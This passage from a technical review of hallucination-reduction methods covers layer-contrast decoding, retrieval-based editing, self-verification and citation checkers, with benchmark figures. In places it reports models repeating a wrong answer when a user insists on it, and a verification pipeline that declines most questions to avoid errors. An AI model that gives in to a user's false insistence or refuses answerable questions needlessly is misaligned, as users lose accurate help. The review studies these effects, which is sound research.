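Truthfulness alone, the sum of the first two rows, fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Without DoLa, LLaMA-33B answered 38% of the questions with "I have no comment", a reply the benchmark counts as true. DoLa cut this to 8%. For example, the model declined to comment on the effects of red shoes without DoLa, but with it replied that they make it harder to hide, which the judge marked as informative and false.

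Most of the gain therefore came from answering more informatively, but some came from a rise in the share of informative answers that were true, from 46% to 53%. If that share had stayed at 46%, the extra informative answers would have raised the combined score only to about 42%. Still, a user of this model would have seen more false statements with DoLa than without it. In the other three models, truthfulness rose by 4 to 12 points, so the 33B result is the least favorable to DoLa of the four, even though it is the largest gain.

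DoLa lowered the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, on FACTOR's news passages from 41% to 22%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that small models store too little knowledge for contrasting their layers to help.

### How much survives on newer models

One of the most impressive original results for layer contrast was partly an artifact of how it was scored. On a multiple-choice measure of how much weight a model gives to true answers, the method raised LLaMA-7B's score from 40.6% to 63.8%. Chuang and colleagues had left out the final conversion to probabilities because the score was higher without it. They reported in an appendix that the method scored 52.2% with the conversion.

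Da Silva and colleagues traced this to the way an answer's score is summed over its words. DoLa's unconverted scores were positive, so each extra word raised the sum instead of lowering it, as negative log-probabilities would. This favored the right answer in some TruthfulQA questions, where it is also the longest. To demonstrate the effect, they made the last layer's ordinary scores positive and added 20 to each, and LLaMA-7B reached 61.5% without any layer contrast.

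They then ran DoLa on ten models with the conversion in place.

| Model | TruthfulQA, one right option | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32% | 58 → 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23 → 26% | 51 → 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29% | 72 → 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32% | 76 → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25% | 67 → 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32% | 76 → 76% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39% | 82 → 82% |

Scores for the remaining three models, Qwen 2 7B and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, changed by three points or less on either test. These are the best results across all the layer ranges and limits tried, which favors DoLa. DoLa does improve the first LLaMA model, but it hardly improves later Llama models on multiple-choice tests.

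Da Silva and colleagues also have a plausible explanation. They measured the probabilities of right and wrong answers at every layer and found that both stay low until they rise sharply at the same layer. An earlier layer therefore has little information about which answer is right, so subtracting its prediction helps little. In OLMo, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training, this pattern was already present after the first 100 billion words. It is not clear why the first LLaMA model benefits so much more than its successors.

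### SLED and active layer contrast

DoLa relies on a single early layer, the one whose output differs most from the final layer's. If this were a good criterion, a wider choice of layers should help, but Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024) report in *SLED* that it made the results worse on Llama 2 7B. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to guide the choice of layer, while SLED avoids the choice by using all the layers.

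For each early layer, SLED takes the change in word scores between that layer and the last one. It then goes through the last layer's top k words. For each, it works out how the early scores would have to move if that word were certain to be right, and measures how closely this direction matches the actual change. It sets negative matches to zero, squares the rest, adds them up over all early layers and scales the totals to sum to one. This gives an estimate m(w) of what the model "knows", which SLED uses to adjust the last layer's scores z_N:

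new score(w) = z_N(w) + β · (m(w) − q_N(w))

The strength β is a setting. Suppose that in the Washington example m is 0.7 for "Olympia" and 0.3 for "Seattle", with β = 2 and k = 2. The score for "Olympia" rises by 0.50 and the score for "Seattle" falls by 0.48, which puts "Olympia" ahead by 69% to 31%. SLED gives words outside the top k a very low score, so it too has a plausibility limit, based on rank. Unlike DoLa, it keeps the last layer's scores and adjusts each by at most β.

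SLED assumes that the change from an early layer to the last one points roughly toward the truth, because training fits the last layer to real text. Zhang, Juan and colleagues checked this on 200 true claims with three Llama 2 models and found that, on average, the last layer predicted the text better than any earlier layer. But an average over true text doesn't show that the assumption holds when the last layer is wrong, which is when a correction matters and the assumption is least secure.

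Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, kept DoLa's formula but changed when it applies. They argue that contrasting at every word disrupts easy words, and that an early mistake then spreads through the rest of the answer. Their method trains a small network to switch the contrast on or off at each word. The network first learns to imitate labels that mark whether the contrast should be on at each word of the training text. It then adjusts through reinforcement learning, with rewards of 1 for correctly switching on and 2 for correctly staying off, and penalties of 1 for a needless contrast and 5 for a missed one. A simpler rule based on the model's confidence did not work. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61–67% with that rule, 68% with ordinary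 decoding and 75% with the trained switch.

The same experiments included DoLa and SLED on open-ended TruthfulQA, which Da Silva and colleagues had not tested. The scores below are truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Ordinary | DoLa | SLED | Active contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0% | 40.8% | 27.5% | 44.7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 41.9% | 57.4% |
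| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 37.9% | 51.8% | 38.0% | 57.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.1% | 41.8% | 29.4% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.4% | 44.7% | 39.8% | 50.5% |

So DoLa still improves open-ended scores on several newer models, and much of the gain again comes from informativeness. On Llama 3.1, informativeness rose from 67% to 87% and truthfulness only from 42% to 47%. When the models wrote long answers to 120 prompts from LongFact, a test that checks each stated fact, DoLa changed the share of correct facts by less than a point in either direction, while active contrast raised it by 0.2 to 2.2 points. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, DoLa lowered accuracy in four of the five models, and active contrast raised it in all five.

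SLED's poor results call for some caution, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues were testing a competing method and had to adapt its code to newer models. Google's Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report much better results in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, with gains on Gemma 3, Mistral and GPT-OSS of up to 16% on two difficult datasets. They both worked on SLED, so neither group is neutral.

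Active contrast also did well on a more practical test, in which models recommend software packages for a programming task and the researchers check whether the packages exist. It reduced the rate of invented packages by up to 9 points. But it requires training, and the contrast can slow decoding. Chuang and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1–8% for DoLa, while the slowdown in the later tests ranged from 2% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite to 56% on GLM-4. The switch adds another 3–5%.

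### Growth is not truth

Huang notes that a word's probability can rise across layers because the model is recalling a fact, following an instruction, or growing more confident in a mistake. DoLa's formula treats all three cases the same way.

Suppose a model is about to name the capital of Australia, again with made-up numbers. The early layer gives "Canberra" 0.25 and "Sydney" 0.05. The upper layers add what the model has learned about Australia, including a great deal of text about Sydney, and the last layer gives "Canberra" 0.50 and "Sydney" 0.40. Ordinary decoding gets this right. But "Canberra" has doubled while "Sydney" has grown eightfold, and both pass the plausibility limit. The same calculation that corrected the answer to "Olympia" therefore makes DoLa give the wrong answer, "Sydney", a probability of 80%.

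A correct word can also lose probability in the later layers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses layer readouts to find where models suppress the correct answer when counting characters. In an arithmetic example from Rashtchian and Juan, a shopper buys six toys at 10 tokens each with a 10% discount, and the model has written "6 x 10". Many of the middle layers predict another "x", which would lead on to the discount, but the last layer predicts "=". If DoLa contrasted the last layer with one of those middle layers, it would push the model further toward "=", because the probability of "=" rose between the two.

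The contrast's benefit therefore depends on whether a model's late layers add more truth than error for a given kind of question. The layer readouts alone are not enough to determine this. DoLa's validation data and the labels used to train the active switch provide some of the missing information, which may partly explain why the switch works more reliably across models than a contrast applied at every word.

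## Retrieving evidence and checking finished claims

Unlike steering and layer contrast, retrieval can supply a fact that the model never learned. But a system that relies on retrieval can fail to find the right passage, to get the model to use it, or to notice where the answer departs from it.

### One answer, from question to correction

Suppose a user asks why one side of their nose always seems blocked. The system turns the question into a search query (some systems first decide whether to search at all). In *SoK*, a review of systems in which a model directs its own searches, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out that users' questions are often too vague to search well, and that a system that searches only once cannot improve the query after seeing the results. For the nose question, it might fetch pages about colds and miss the normal cycle in which congestion alternates between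 the nostrils. Questions that join several facts are riskier because the system needs the first fact before it can search for the next. Huang notes that a mistake in the first fact can direct the remaining searches to the wrong subject.

Retrieval scores passages for relevance and adds the best few to the prompt. A relevant page can still be out of date, and five pages that agree may all derive from one article. When retrieval works, it can improve accuracy greatly. Huang cites a test of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts and false premises. Search results raised its accuracy by 47 points under strict grading, which covered every statement in the answer, and by 31 points under looser grading, which mainly covered the central one. Going from one search result to five added 9.2 points, but going from ten to fifteen added only 2.0.

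The model then writes a draft with the retrieved passages in its prompt. It may overlook a fact in the middle of a long prompt or add things the passages don't contain. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) gives an example draft, which claims that the nostrils alternate, that they switch every 45 minutes during sleep, that this stops mucus from building up, and that the process is called the nasal cycle. The paper's system skips the earlier search and starts from any finished text. It uses PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, for most of the remaining steps.

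A system has to break a draft into pieces before checking it. RARR does this by having PaLM write questions about the draft. For a draft about the nasal cycle, the questions cover whether the nostrils switch, how often, why, and what the cycle is called. RARR repeats this step three times and pools the questions, because a claim that no question covers goes unchecked. When Gao and colleagues inspected 40 drafts, the questions covered everything in more than 80% of them.

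RARR searches the web for each question and keeps the most relevant passage, up to four sentences long. The wording of the search can change the result. When a draft stated that California produces the most peaches, searching for that sentence found an article that repeated the claim, while searching for the neutral question of which state produces the most found a newer article that named South Carolina. Claims that most people take for granted, such as that video games need electricity, are also hard to support because few pages state them.

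Finally, PaLM compares the answers that the draft and the passage give to the question, and edits the draft only if they disagree. The passage gives an average of about two hours between nostril switches, from a small 2016 study, so RARR changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the rest alone. This is one of the demonstrations that Gao and colleagues used to teach PaLM the task, but the edit isn't quite sound because the draft's figure was for sleep, which the passage doesn't mention.

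Comparing the answers before editing prevents worse mistakes. Without that step, PaLM used evidence that ships' ballast water often carries invasive species to rewrite a sentence about starfish spreading on ocean currents, so that it blamed ballast water instead. Even with the step, RARR changed the original network of an old police series from NBC to MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, because a page offered the series on MeTV. RARR also tends to keep claims when it finds no evidence either way, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of these are hallucinations it should remove.

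### Support gained and meaning lost

An editor could achieve perfect support by replacing the draft with the page it retrieved. Gao and colleagues therefore used two measures. One is the share of sentences that human judges found fully supported by the evidence. The other is how much of the draft survives:

preservation = intent × max(1 − characters edited / original length, 0)

Intent is 1 if the judges decide the revision fully preserves what the draft was meant to convey, and 0 otherwise. The comparison was with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia, and both editors received the same evidence.

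| Drafts | Editor | Sentences supported | Drafts with intent preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3% | 16.0% |
| | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4% | 90.0% |
| PaLM, reasoning | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7% | 6.0% |
| | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5% | 92.6% |
| LaMDA, conversation | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7% | 39.7% |
| | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3% | 95.6% |

On factual answers, EFEC raised support by 12.9 points and RARR by 8.0, but EFEC kept the original intent in only 16.0% of drafts, compared with 90.0% for RARR. EFEC often deleted information. For example, one draft named the judge who led an Indian pay commission and gave the years the commission began and reported. EFEC reduced this to one sentence about when the commission began, while RARR kept all three details and corrected the reporting year from 2016 to 2015.

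Both editors are now outdated, and Gao and colleagues note that EFEC was trained only on single sentences, so the comparison was uneven. But the trade-off applies to any editor. RARR left more than half of the sentences in the factual answers without full support. When the researchers edited 30 of these drafts by hand, they reached full support with a preservation score of 88%, which shows that much better results were possible.

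Better-supported drafts did not always give more correct answers. After RARR's edits, the short answers that PaLM extracted from the factual drafts were about 5% more accurate. On the reasoning drafts, accuracy fell slightly for every editor tested. This is partly because RARR edits claims one at a time. In one draft, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

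### When the model questions itself

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use a similar sequence without search. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test it, answers those questions from memory, and revises the draft. This can help even though the answers come from the same parameters as the mistakes. When Llama 65B, the largest of the original LLaMA models, listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about each person correctly. This fits the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found in much newer models.

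The check works better if the model answers the questions without the draft in its prompt. On a test of biographies, Llama 65B's FActScore was 55.9% without checking. Having the model write the questions and answers in a single prompt raised it to 60.8%, and answering each question in a separate prompt without the draft raised it to 63.7%. Adding a step that compared each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%. Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions, perhaps because models' answers tend to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggests.

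The biographies also got shorter, from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Multiplying these counts by the scores shows roughly how many facts of each kind were lost. Unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 per biography to 3.5, and supported ones from about 9.3 to 8.8, so the method mostly removed errors. It was less selective on the lists of people, where the version with the highest precision removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones, a loss that Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. On questions with several answers, the share of right answers that the model found rose from 38% to 46%, which is some evidence that the method also improves recall.

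If the model never learned a fact, its second answer is no better informed than its first. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without external data the method may confirm wrong answers, particularly in specialized fields such as engineering. Consistent with this, the search-based system PerplexityAI scored lower overall (61.6%) than the self-checking Llama in the biography test but did better on very rare facts.

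### Changing who does the checking

A check can use new evidence, a different model from the one that wrote the draft, or both. RARR uses new evidence, but when PaLM wrote the draft, PaLM also checks it. *EduGuard*, by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), includes a test of a different model as the checker in a programming tutor. Llama 3.1 8B writes the tutor's answers, and a smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, checks them.

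The tutor splits its answer into claims and retrieves three passages of course material for each. The checker counts a claim as supported if it assigns at least a 65% probability that the claim follows from one of the passages. If more than 20% of the claims are unsupported, the tutor rewrites the answer once. If the second version also fails, the tutor declines to answer and offers guidance.

On 600 questions, 10.0% of claims were hallucinated without a checker, 7.7% when Llama checked itself, and 4.9% with the separate checker. The 95% intervals for the last two overlap slightly (5.6–10.1% and 3.4–6.7%), but a paired test against a very similar self-checking baseline was statistically significant, so the difference is probably real.

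Hossain and colleagues credit the separation between the two models, but newly retrieved evidence may also contribute. The separate checker receives new passages for every claim, while the self-checking baseline only critiques and revises its own answer. The hallucination measure also favors the full system because it counts unsupported claims, which the checker screens out. The share of correct answers rose by less, from 86.8% without a checker to 87.4% with self-checking and 90.1% with the separate checker.

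Tightening the threshold to allow only 10% of claims to be unsupported cut hallucination to 3.8%, but it also raised the share of acceptable responses that the tutor needlessly refused or rewrote from 9.7% to 18.6%. In a sample of 110 errors, the most common cause was a missing or vague passage, at 31%. Another 24% involved claims about how code behaves, and checking these may require running the code.

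### Fewer errors, far fewer answers

Withholding answers can have a much larger effect. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) describes a system entered in CRAG-MM, a competition with questions about photographs, many taken with smart glasses. The system uses an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that can read images. The model writes one answer with retrieved passages and another without, and compares them to see whether they agree. It then checks the answer in more detail and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. The system returns the answer only if the two versions agree and the confidence is at least 0.9, or 1.0 if it found no useful passage. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know".

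| | Right | Declined | Hallucinated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 15.4% | 59.6% | −34.6% |
| Retrieval alone | 27.9% | 9.6% | 62.5% | −34.6% |
| Full pipeline | 14.4% | 82.7% | 2.9% | 11.5% |

Retrieval alone gave slightly more right answers than the model without retrieval, but also more wrong ones. The full pipeline nearly eliminated hallucinations but roughly halved the number of right answers. Its last step can only pass on or withhold an answer, not correct it, and much of the reduction in hallucinations came from declining to answer.

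The checks filtered answers well. Retrieval alone was right on 31% of the questions it answered, and the full pipeline on 83%. If retrieval alone had declined questions at random until it answered as few as the full pipeline, it would have answered about 5% of all questions correctly and 12% incorrectly. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 104 questions, on which the full pipeline gave 15 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so the 83% is imprecise.

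The competition's scoring also encouraged this caution. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so a system that declined every question would score zero and easily beat retrieval alone. On these figures, the full pipeline scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.23 times the reward for a right one. A user who can quickly verify a suggestion might set the penalty lower than that.

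The contribution of each check is less clear. When Chen and colleagues switched off the detailed check, or both checks, the system declined 95% of questions. They conclude that verification recovers good answers that an overcautious system would withhold. They may be right, but one would expect a system without checks to answer more often, and they do not explain why this one answered less often.

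### Whether models accept a correction

All of these methods assume that a model will correct itself when given good evidence. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested this assumption in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, using difficult research questions and four open-weight models. They collected questions that each model got wrong from memory, then gave the model passages containing the right answer, either alone or after a conversation in which its wrong answer had already appeared. The table shows how many points accuracy fell when the wrong answer came first.

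| Model | Model had stated it confidently | User insisted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss 120B | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the models nearly always corrected their own mistake, with at least 92% accuracy after a confident wrong answer, but Nemotron often repeated the mistake. When the user insisted on a wrong answer, gpt-oss more often switched from a right answer to declining to answer than to agreeing with the user.

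Results were much worse when the passages were on topic but did not contain the answer. Among responses that committed to an answer, pooled across the four models, an earlier mistake reappeared 82% of the time if it had been stated confidently and 59% of the time if it had been hedged. A claim check that retrieves a merely related passage can therefore confirm the draft's mistake, which is another reason to hide the draft from the checker.

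Pagadala and colleagues also let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for themselves. Across 100 questions, showing 20 results per search instead of five added 8.6 percentage points to the share of answer-bearing pages found, but only 0.5 points to accuracy, a gain indistinguishable from zero. One reason may be that the models didn't open the right pages. In a test with about 25 questions per model, the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, but the models opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs.

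Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt worked much better, raising accuracy over a neutral passage by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron still searched until it reached its 20-round limit without giving an answer. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it gave a readable answer. Its main problem here was failing to stop and answer, which better retrieval would not fix. Both are mid-sized open-weight models, and leading models may handle such searches better.

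### Error rates of leading models

Leading models still make errors when they can search the web. In 2025, OpenAI found that, with browsing enabled, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims in real ChatGPT traffic were incorrect, compared with 9.6% for the faster gpt-5-main and 12.7% for the older reasoning model o3. Error rates depend heavily on the questions. On public sets of fact-seeking prompts, also with browsing, OpenAI reported rates of at most 5.7% for each of five models, including o3, whose rate was more than twice as high in ChatGPT traffic.

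Several 2026 models have been tested on what they recall without documents. Claude Fable 5 recalled more facts than any other model tested on AA-Omniscience, but according to *Behold Mythos!* it ranked only 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. In tests of another model, Opus 5, Anthropic found what it called a surprising number of confident answers that the model was actually unsure about.

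We can't tell from these figures how much search would reduce errors, because they come from different models and different questions. Developers' test settings also make comparisons harder. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) notes that the launch post for GPT-6 Astra gives the model's highest scores at any effort setting, so users at other settings may see worse results. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, also told Fortune that the model's technical documentation does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. To measure the effect of search, a developer would have to run one model on the same questions with search on and off, at the same effort setting, and report how often it declined to answer in each case.

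## Checking citations in scientific text

A citation check needs separate tests for whether the cited work exists, whether its authors, title, year and identifier are correct, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

Suppose a manuscript on sleep cites "Evening Exercise and Sleep Latency in Older Adults", and a language model made up the title and authors. The reference includes a real DOI, the permanent identifier that a publisher registers for an article, but it leads to a paper about rust on steel bridges. A check that only follows the DOI would pass this reference. A search for the title would find no such paper, and comparing the reference with the DOI's record would show that the title and authors don't match. Anyone who opened the linked paper would also find nothing in it about sleep.

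The tests also lead to different corrections. If a citation gives the wrong year for a real paper, an editor can correct it. If the paper doesn't exist, the editor has to find another source or remove the sentence. If the paper exists but doesn't support the sentence, correcting the citation's details won't fix the problem.

References like this one, which combine a real DOI with invented details, are rare. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) classified 72 hallucinated references that earlier audits had found in papers. Only two were of this kind, while 40 were entirely invented. The example is still useful because it passes a weak check but fails a better one.

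### Matching a reference to a record

Most checkers run the first two tests together. They search a bibliographic database for the closest real paper and measure how well it matches. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a simple version. A small language model splits the reference into title, authors, journal and year. The tool then searches Semantic Scholar, a free index of more than 200 million papers, and scores each candidate from 0 to 100:

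score = 0.60 × title match + 0.25 × author match + 0.15 × journal match

The author match is the share of cited surnames that appear in the candidate's author list. The tool keeps the best candidate and labels the reference "verified" at 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below 60.

Suppose the closest real paper to the sleep reference has a very similar title (90) and appeared in the cited journal (100), but has different authors (0). The score is 54 + 0 + 15 = 69, so the label is "partial". Now suppose the language model fails to extract the authors from the reference. The tool uses the title score in place of the author score, which raises the total to 54 + 22.5 + 15 = 91.5, and it verifies a paper that does not exist. The score does not use the DOI, so the tool never finds the bridge paper.

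Neralla and colleagues tried the tool on 100 known fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. It labeled 66 "likely hallucinated" and 28 "partial", and verified the other 6. All six had a title match of at least 92.9, and in two of them the tool had found no authors. The average title match was 62 and the average author match only 8, so author mismatches reveal most fabrications, even though the formula gives the title match more than twice as much weight. The test included no genuine references, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

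Kim and colleagues built a stricter checker, bibtex-updater, which uses no language model. It first looks for problems that are quick to detect, such as a DOI that does not resolve or a year in the future. It then searches three databases by title and first author, picks the best candidate, and compares the DOI, title, authors, year and venue one by one. It can leave a reference undecided. In its main test, it caught all 26 references that combined a real DOI with invented details.

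### Why checkers flag genuine references

One paper can have several legitimate records because researchers often post a preprint before publishing in a journal. The two versions can differ in year, DOI and even author list. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, found both versions for 45% of the 250 quantum computing papers they sampled. A checker that has only the journal version on record may treat a correct reference to the preprint as an error.

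Variations in accents, hyphens, transliterated names and journal titles cause similar trouble. Standard abbreviations such as "Proc. Natl. Acad. Sci. U.S.A." fell below bibtex-updater's matching threshold and caused many false alarms. The tool had particular difficulty with biomedical references, which often give authors' initials and may use either the online or the print year. In a test on references from biomedicine and from computer science outside machine learning, it wrongly flagged 37.5% of the genuine ones. On a cleaned-up set of older biomedical papers the figure was 11.2%, but the tool gave a result for only 29% of the genuine references.

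The databases also have gaps. Kim and colleagues searched three databases for the title of every reference and compared rules for judging each reference from the results.

| Rule for flagging a reference | Fabrications caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| No database has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

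Real papers are often missing from one database, so the first rule flags most of them. The last rule avoids this, but it misses any fabrication that attaches false details to a real title. A better rule, roughly the one bibtex-updater uses, flags a reference if every database lacks it or if a record contradicts it. A checker also has to distinguish a missing record from a failed search. During the tests, Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key, and a tool that confused the two would have counted each rejection as evidence of fabrication.

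Language models that check references from memory also have trouble with recent papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references in the main test, which were mostly from 2021–2023, and 76% of genuine references from 2024–2025. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such rise, but they had later training data and may have seen more of the 2024–2025 papers. When the models tested wrongly flagged biomedical papers from 2026, they gave the date as the reason nearly nine times in ten, for example saying that 2026 is in the future.

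### Missed fabrications and false alarms

HALLMARK contains 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are genuine and 1,490 contain one of 14 kinds of error. The genuine ones come mainly from five machine learning conferences. Kim and colleagues made most of the faulty ones by altering real references. A language model wrote some of the others, and 108 come from real incidents. The errors range from placeholder authors such as "John Doe" to slightly wrong titles such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need".

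The table gives results on the main test split of 1,119 references. Unless it states otherwise, each language model answered from memory.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Genuine references flagged | Flags that are right if 2% of references are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the DOI works | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
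| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 24.8% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

Among the models working from memory, the two Claude models best balanced catching faulty references with accepting genuine ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught about as many faulty references but also flagged most of the genuine ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely flagged a genuine reference but missed more than half of the faulty ones. Subtle errors were the hardest to catch. GPT-5.1 caught only 45% of references that listed another paper's authors and 58% of those with titles that were nearly right.

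Database access helped GPT-5.1 less than one might expect, because the model often flagged a reference as soon as one search came back empty. In the better arrangement, shown in the last row of the table, bibtex-updater settles the clear cases and passes only the undecided ones, about a fifth of the total, to a language model that can search. These figures are probably optimistic, since Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. On 341 real ChatGPT citations from many disciplines, the tool caught all 139 invented works but only 3 of the 12 real works with wrong authors.

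The results for language models are also unstable. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 points, and Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of genuine references in May 2026 but 15.4% in September. The ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucination. If the definition excludes real papers cited with the wrong venue, flagging one is a false alarm. Under a definition of this kind, bibtex-updater alone beats the two-stage system.

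### When fabrications are rare

More than half of the references in the main test were faulty, but nearly all references in real manuscripts are genuine, so false alarms matter far more there.

Take 10,000 references, 200 of them fabricated. At the rates in the table, Claude Opus 4.7 would catch 181 of the 200. It would also flag 15.4% of the 9,800 genuine references, which is 1,509. Of its 1,690 flags, 181 would be right, or 10.7%. In general,

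share of flags that are right = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

where p is the share of references that are fabricated, d is the share of fabrications the checker catches, and f is the share of genuine references it flags. When p is small, f matters more than it seems to. If only 0.5% of references were fabricated, just 2.9% of Opus 4.7's flags would be right. Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic figure for a conference, but they also report that the rate they measured on real submissions was indistinguishable from zero.

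Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long reference list. If a checker wrongly flags 5.1% of genuine references and its mistakes are independent, a paper with 50 genuine references has a 1 − 0.949⁵⁰, or about 93%, chance of receiving at least one false flag. A conference that rejected every flagged paper would therefore reject almost all papers with reference lists this long, even if every reference were genuine.

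ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference, ran an automated reference checker on its submissions and rejected papers without review if they contained confirmed fabrications. Kim and colleagues say ICLR also reported a significant false-positive rate, but they give no figure. They advise having a person check each flag, since a flag amounts to an accusation against a named author. Authors checking their own references before submission may reasonably prefer a checker that flags too much, because a false alarm takes only a minute to resolve, while a missed fabrication could get the paper rejected.

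### Altered references and real ones

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on two sets of references. The first has 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 fakes, which they made by altering clean database entries, for example by paraphrasing a title, adding an author or changing a DOI. They collected the second set from real manuscripts and public records and checked it by hand. It has 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones.

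They also built their own checker. One model reads the references from the PDF, and the system compares each one with references it has already verified. If the two are similar enough, it accepts the reference immediately. Otherwise it searches the web, and a second model compares the title, authors, venue and identifier with what it finds. If any of these don't match, the system checks Google Scholar and publishers' pages before deciding. It allows for name variants and for the usual differences between a preprint and its published version. The sleep reference should fail, because no record has its title and authors. Accepting similar references without a search looks risky, though, because a slightly wrong title might be close enough to a verified one to pass.

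| Checker | Altered set: fakes missed | Altered set: genuine flagged | Real set: fakes missed | Real set: genuine flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.6% | 0.0% | 21.6% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 93.8% | 25.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.8% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 10.6% | 82.2% | 10.6% |
| GPTZero (commercial tool) | 27.6% | 17.4% | 27.6% | 47.0% |
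| The new pipeline | 2.9% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

The new pipeline did best on the real set by a wide margin, and Llama 3.3 missed the most fakes on both sets. GPT-5.2's results show how misleading clean test data can be. The model flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the altered set, but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real set.

Shi and colleagues argue that the altered set is a good stand-in for real errors because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both. But that comparison leaves out the genuine references, where GPTZero's false alarms rose from 17% to 47%. The altered set may imitate fabrications well but make genuine references look much tidier than they are in practice.

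The researchers also found that the chat versions of leading models did not reliably search even when told to, which may explain part of the poor results. Their own pipeline always searches unless it recognizes the reference. The comparison favors it, because the labels also came from web searches, followed by a manual check. Its 75% precision on the real set depends on 14% of those references being faulty. If only 2% were faulty, the same error rates would make about 27% of its flags correct, close to the figure for bibtex-updater.

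### Repairing an entry

A checker that has found the right record can correct the reference instead of flagging it. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on BibTeX entries, the structured records that many scientists use to generate their reference lists. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 papers and asked them to write an entry for each, with web search on.

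The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. Most errors were omissions, and only 1.8% of fields were invented. Accuracy was 92.7% for highly cited papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025–2026, even though the models searched in nearly every case. Rao and Callison-Burch think that models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory, but they acknowledge that the companies' interfaces don't show whether a given field was copied or recalled.

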